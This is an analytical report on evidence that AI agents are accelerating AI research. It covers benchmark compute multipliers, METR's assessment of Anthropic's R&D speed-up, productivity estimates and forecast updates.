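
compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needed for a given score / GPU time the model needed for it

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. When the two runs end with different scores, the comparison uses the worse one.

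GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and Fable 5.1 achieved about 1.7, though its interval extends below 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the models' results on them differ greatly. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

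The best models' final scores, measured from a naive solution, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no such acceleration. If the recent trend in the multiplier continued for 14.6 months, the multiplier would grow about 29-fold while the final score doubled. A model can become much faster at reaching what an expert would find without its final score improving much.

The multiplier is equivalent to giving the laboratory more experiment compute, not to making training more efficient. With Greenblatt's exponents, research input grows with experiment compute to the power 0.45, so a 2.3-fold increase in compute multiplies research input by 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45. If the multiplier doubled four more times over the next year, it would reach about 37, equivalent to about five times the research input of the expert baseline. That assumes an advantage measured on one chip carries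 over to a whole laboratory, which nobody has shown.

Agents were much cheaper than the experts. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including GPU time, whereas an average run by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. A laboratory could afford about 32 runs by the model for the price of one by an expert, though many of the model's runs might lead to the same finding.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking can replace experiments. They made one version of Opus 5.0 generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. This version was about 1.4 times as efficient with compute as the ordinary one and cost 53% more in total. The interval around the 1.4 estimate includes no improvement, but efficiency also rose as reasoning effort increased across the model's lower settings. This is modest evidence that labour can substitute for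 experiment compute within a fixed task.

### Why both results can be true

InnovationEval and TasteVal used quite different tasks, which may explain why one found agents far behind human researchers and the other found an agent ahead of them.

| | InnovationEval | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a post-training method | Improve a score by choosing experiments |
| Human standard | A successful published method | The best of a few experts on each task |
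| Compute for the agent | 3,000 GPU-hours | 40 GPU-hours |
| Number of tasks | 1 | 8 |
| Who writes the code | The model under test | A fixed coding agent |
| Best result | 15% of the human gain | 2.3x the expert's compute efficiency |

The human standard in InnovationEval was much tougher than the one in TasteVal. It was a published method that works well, which comes from a successful research project, and many other projects fail. The experts in TasteVal had 40 hours of GPU time and 4 to 16 hours of paid reading to prepare.

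Doing well on TasteVal also doesn't require invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, along with about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their solutions, 72% combined known methods, 20% followed a standard recipe and 8% changed the structure of an existing method. An agent that searches quickly can beat a person when a good combination of known methods is enough to win.

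Differences between the models explain less of the contrast between the TasteVal and InnovationEval results. Opus 5.5 has no published result on InnovationEval, but Fable 5.1 took both tests. It matched or beat the experts in TasteVal, while in InnovationEval it failed to implement a working version of a method it had probably read about. The separate coding agent is also an unlikely explanation, because Opus 4.8 did about as well in TasteVal when it handled the whole task itself.

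The results are therefore consistent if agents are good at searching among known methods and poor at going beyond them. How much this weakness matters depends on where efficiency gains come from. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most came from a few inventions such as the Transformer, in which case current agents would have trouble supplying the next one. Millidge argues that most came from many modest improvements to training data, in which case agents may already have most of the skills they need. The weakness may also be starting to ease, since Jaffe and Sherburn found that models rarely altered the structure of an existing method before GPT-5.6 Sol.

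Lack of compute does not explain the absence of inventions. Running for TasteVal's 40 hours at 40% of 10^15 operations a second uses about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. That is more than the total for all the experiments in the original Transformer paper, which Barnett estimates at about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

Scale is a bigger problem for using what the agents find. Even 3,000 hours on a chip of that speed come to only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/20,000 of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Methods that help a small model may do nothing for a large one, and none of these tests tried an agent's discovery near frontier scale. The little evidence that discoveries transfer to larger models covers only a small increase in size. gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* reports that an agent run by Andrej Karpathy found an 11% improvement to nanochat, a small language-model project he had already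 tuned by hand, and that the changes also worked when he doubled the layers from 12 to 24.

### Research without a score

Agents in the speedrun and in TasteVal can measure their progress quickly and reliably. Researchers working on large models often have to build their own measure and may not know for months whether it was a good one. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four of their tasks. In almost every run, the models built their own test sets. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's also fell by more than half. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the score.

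The agents interpreted uncertain results less well than the experts did. The best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment with another seed. Models are getting better at predicting how an experiment will turn out, which could save a laboratory from running it. They have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, but on the current trend they will not close 90% of it until about 2030.

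METR published a wider set of results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measure of how long a task models can complete, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that takes judgement than at coding.

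One of the new tasks asked models to design an evaluation of AI systems that METR could use. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

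TasteVal leaves out one part of research taste, which is choosing a direction. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to this by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The test measures agreement with experts, so it cannot show who was right when a model disagreed with them. Proposals for more efficient training might also be easier to judge than safety proposals.

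The newest models still fall short in everyday research work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November test of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's tasks. These tasks are not machine-learning experiments as such. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on its capabilities index.

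## Whether progress inside AI laboratories has sped up

In public tests, agents work alone on small models, without a company's private methods. Inside a laboratory, researchers choose the problems, give agents the routine work and can try promising results on much larger models. Agents could therefore speed up a company's progress even if they rarely invent anything by themselves. Outsiders normally cannot see whether this has happened, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its internal records.

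### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), describes the design. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. METR never tried the unreleased models itself and, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), did not ask to.

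METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3x or 3x, and its team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

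METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Including these models raises the estimate from the roughly 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes with a new model) to 1.9x. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in pace before or after. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

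However, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

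When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make Anthropic's trend the better guide. The public evidence does not favour either explanation.

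METR also relied on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most direct evidence on whether gains in compute efficiency have sped up. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not have settled the question.

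Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and Bot Mutiny lists two possible conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and Brinsa mentions one researcher who thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

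Most of AI's contribution seems to come from helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". This fits the public tests, in which agents searched well among known methods but rarely went beyond them.

METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Lorica reports that the finding also covers only the next year. At the new pace, that is about long enough for one more hundredfold gain in effective compute, so the finding provides little evidence about later gains.

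### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI speeds up its progress rose during 2026. In April, its system card for Mythos Preview put the effect "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, as METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) recounts. In an August risk report quoted by Brinsa, the company said AI had sped up progress significantly, but still by less than twofold.

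The private version of that report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

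The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must be a plausible cause. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

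In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### What a faster index says about compute efficiency

An index score does not measure how many operations a better method saves. To convert points into effective compute, an analyst has to decide how many points a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to. Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at about 15 points on Epoch AI's version of the index.

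On Anthropic's version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November 2026. If a tenfold increase in effective compute also corresponds to 15 points on this scale, effective compute grew by a factor of 10^(38.9/15), or about 390x, in 21 months, well over the hundredfold gain of one generation. But if a tenfold increase corresponds to 20 points, the gain is 88x, and if it corresponds to 12 points, the gain is about 1,700x.

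The word "twice" is also easy to misread. Because scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling their rate of increase squares the annual growth factor. Effective compute that used to grow 15x a year would now grow 225x. If the index rises m times as fast as before while training compute keeps growing by the same factor c each year, the annual efficiency gain changes from a to

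a′ = (a × c)^m / c

The table starts from training compute growing 5x a year and efficiency growing 3x.

| Speed-up in the index (m) | Implied efficiency gain per year | Years for 100x efficiency | Years for 100x effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3x | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.1x (lowest estimate) | 3.9x | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 8.9x | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 34x | 1.3 | 0.9 |
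| 2.9x (highest estimate) | about 500x | 0.7 | 0.6 |

METR's main estimate is an annual efficiency gain of 34x, which, taken literally, would give a hundredfold gain in under 16 months. The estimate deserves some suspicion because it is more than three times Epoch AI's best guess for the whole industry.

Better tools, longer reasoning and training aimed at benchmarks can all raise the index without reducing the compute needed to train a model. METR also noted that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks. The trend therefore depends increasingly on the few hard tests that remain. METR is uncertain about the link between these scores and wider real-world ability.

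Anthropic's pretraining loss has recently been falling twice as fast as before, which is consistent with METR's figure. But either result could come from better methods, bigger training runs, or both.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra inferred from METR's public conclusion how much AI must be helping each researcher.

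If faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in overall progress, algorithmic efficiency must have supplied all the extra growth, so its own growth rate must have more than doubled. If algorithms used to supply a share s of the logarithmic growth in effective compute, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the total growth rate. That is 3 times as fast if s is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds, which matches Cotra's range of about 2.5x to 3x. Cotra widened this range to between 2x and 3x because the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are both uncertain.

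Algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour, and Cotra assumed that the two inputs are about equally important. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, research input then grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or between 4x and 9x. Greenblatt's exponents, which give labour slightly more weight, would lower the range to between 3.5x and 7.4x.

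Cotra's last step accounts for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guessed that after several months of acceleration, AI must be making researchers about 10 times as fast, though substantially more or less would also be plausible.

A worked example shows how rough that figure is. Suppose efficiency used to grow 3x a year and r, the return to research, is 2. If algorithms improve twice as fast for six months, efficiency ends up 1.7 times as high as it would have been at the old pace. With these values, the labour needed to keep up the faster pace rises by the same factor, from 4x to about 7x. If algorithms improve three times as fast, it rises from 9x to 27x. If r is 1.2 instead, the labour needed after six months is 10x in the first case and 56x in the second. Cotra's 10x is towards the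 lower end of this range.

A tenfold increase of this kind is a much larger gain than a tenfold larger staff would bring, because people on a larger staff get in one another's way. Cotra compared it to a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. AI would have to speed up their reading, thinking and discussion as much as their coding.

### Staff polls and lines of code

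Cotra noted that the 10x figure agrees well with what Anthropic's staff say. In October, they reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Brinsa explains that the staff's figures came from informal emoji polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. METR treated them as very loose evidence.

There are good reasons for that caution. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor judges of their own speed. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR trial in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Unlike Anthropic's staff, those developers had little experience with AI, but they misjudged even the direction of the effect.

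A reported speed-up can also mean different things. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt offers a strict test for an earlier claim of 4x. The claim is true if Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models passed this test. Someone who votes for 12x in a poll may be thinking only of the tasks they use AI for.

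Kwa tried to measure the help from outside, using the amount of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the rest of their work went no faster, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives

researcher speed-up = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, but the overall speed-up hardly depends on that assumption. If the two are strong complements, researchers move their time into other work as coding becomes quicker. They would then produce eight times the code only if AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and the overall speed-up would be 2.75x. If the two are close substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, each hour is only about four times as productive, and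 the speed-up is 3.1x. The results are similar because an eightfold rise in code is close to e², or about 7.4, the one value at which the elasticity has almost no effect.

The quality of the code is a bigger problem. If AI helps less with important code than with routine scripts, the speed-up is between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same job, with a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial of 1.83 times as many. Correcting for that as well lowers the speed-up to about 1.8x to 2.1x. Staff may also write things that nobody would have bothered to make by hand, such as a chart of the links between a project's tasks. Kwa settled on a speed-up of about 2.5x from coding agents alone and noted that colleagues at METR disagreed.

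With Greenblatt's exponents, a 2.8x speed-up for researchers would make research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the overall speed of research would require a 3.5x speed-up for researchers. Kwa guessed in July that Anthropic could reach this within a year or so, but if METR is right, Anthropic reached it in three or four months.

Kwa's figure is for the spring and Cotra's is for the autumn, so both could be right. But more code alone cannot explain the difference between them, because under Kwa's formula a tenfold speed-up would take a hundredfold rise in code. Either AI now helps a great deal with work other than coding, or researchers are much less than 10 times as fast and something else accounts for the rest of the speed-up.

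### How much credit belongs to extra chips

Faster growth in experiment compute is a likely explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Cotra's calculation assumes that the company's research compute stayed on its earlier trend, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it probably did not. When AI lets researchers write up and test ideas faster, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible company would buy more. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but not faster growth in research compute.

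Tadepalli used Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also gives researchers K times as much compute, labour accounts for 55% of the logarithmic gain and compute for 45%. METR had attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli split that 80% in the same proportions, attributing 44% of the whole speed-up to AI and 36% to research compute. The remaining 20% is still attributed to other factors.

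The result depends on how much research compute rose compared with labour. If labour rises by a factor of K and compute by K^s, then s is 1 when compute rises as much as labour and 0 when it stays on its old trend. Labour's share of the gain is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45s).

| How far compute kept up (s) | AI's share of the gain from labour and compute | AI's share of the whole speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 44% |
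| 0.5 | 71% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 64% |
| 0 | 100% | 80% |

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, summarises Tadepalli's discussion of several ways this argument could fail. The most serious is that extra compute may become more expensive as a company uses more of it, because the company has to buy scarce chips or divert them from training and customers. For AI to account for 80% of the gain it shares with compute, the cost of an additional unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5x each time compute use doubled. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when that cost rises 4x.

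Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. For that to give AI the same 80%, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading laboratory had been so careless. Another possible explanation is that labour should have about 90% of the weight in the formula instead of 55%. But companies spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests that labour's weight is, if anything, lower than 55%.

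Comments from Anthropic's staff support Tadepalli's view. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said their only remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute. The company could probably afford more chips too. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue is growing about 10x a year, compared with 3x to 4x for OpenAI. None of this shows how much compute Anthropic's researchers received, and the 44% figure was calculated from a model of sensible behaviour.

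The objection also lowers Cotra's result. If compute rises as much as labour, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes only two to three times the labour, instead of 4x to 9x. After six months at the new pace, with r at 2, the labour required rises to about 2.6x to 5.2x. That range is much easier to reconcile with Kwa's 2.5x for the spring, and it would mean that staff exaggerated heavily when they voted for 12x.

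METR and Tadepalli may disagree mainly about how to divide credit between AI and research compute. METR may have credited AI with the effects of extra compute because that compute would have been little use without AI. The distinction still matters for whether the gains can last, because a company that needs more chips for each new speed-up cannot keep accelerating on fixed hardware. METR found that experiment compute would not be a serious bottleneck over the next year, but this may only mean that Anthropic can afford to buy more.

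Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute figures would test Tadepalli's claim if they separated research from training and from serving customers, and included data from before October 2025.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

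The most detailed published study covers only one company, Anthropic. OpenAI's figures also suggest a change in 2026. Its pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in February as before, and its internal coding agents used a rapidly growing share of research compute. But the faster fall in loss may reflect a delayed increase in scale, and the agents' share of compute measures an input to research rather than its results.

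AI capabilities had started to improve faster before agents could do much research. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) fitted straight and curved trends to four measures of capability and compared how well each trend predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A new training method can therefore produce a burst of progress without AI doing the research, which is a reason to be careful about attributing Anthropic's later burst to AI.

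If AI makes researchers much more productive, public discoveries should also become more frequent. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), which plots every public series of discoveries they could find. The rate of discovery had risen sharply for software security flaws and somewhat for mathematical results. It showed no dramatic change for optimizations, the category closest to algorithmic efficiency.

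The study is rough, as it relies on looking for changes in slope. Its result for mathematics is already out of date, because AI systems have since produced many new proofs. Its finding on optimizations is more relevant here and is modest evidence against a general acceleration in algorithms. However, Cunningham and Rush point out that laboratories may be making discoveries they do not disclose, and a better training recipe is the kind of discovery they would keep secret.

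### How the forecasts compare

METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

Most participants in METR's 2025 pilot study thought a larger change, a threefold acceleration lasting two years, was unlikely before 2029. Anthropic's speed-up is not yet close to that. If effective compute used to grow 15x a year, a threefold acceleration means about 3,400x a year. Anthropic's speed-up of 1.9x gives about 170x a year and has lasted only one year. The forecasts could still prove reasonable, but the participants made them before anyone had evidence of a speed-up as large as Anthropic's.

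The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier on 10 November in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters who wrote the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so their forecast is not independent of METR's assessment.

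Cotra went further and wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year if the acceleration compounds. Without ever more hardware, this would require a self-sustaining feedback loop. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustains itself with about 15% more research effort for every point on the index, or about 7% if efficiency has been growing 10x a year.

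The staff polls allow a rough check. If AI gave researchers no help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and makes them 12 times as fast now, the speed-up has grown by 6.6% a point over the 39 points between that model and Fable 5.2, slightly below even the lower threshold. If the true speed-up is 5x, the growth is 4.2% a point. On these figures, AI has greatly sped up progress at Anthropic, but the feedback alone has not been strong enough to keep progress accelerating.
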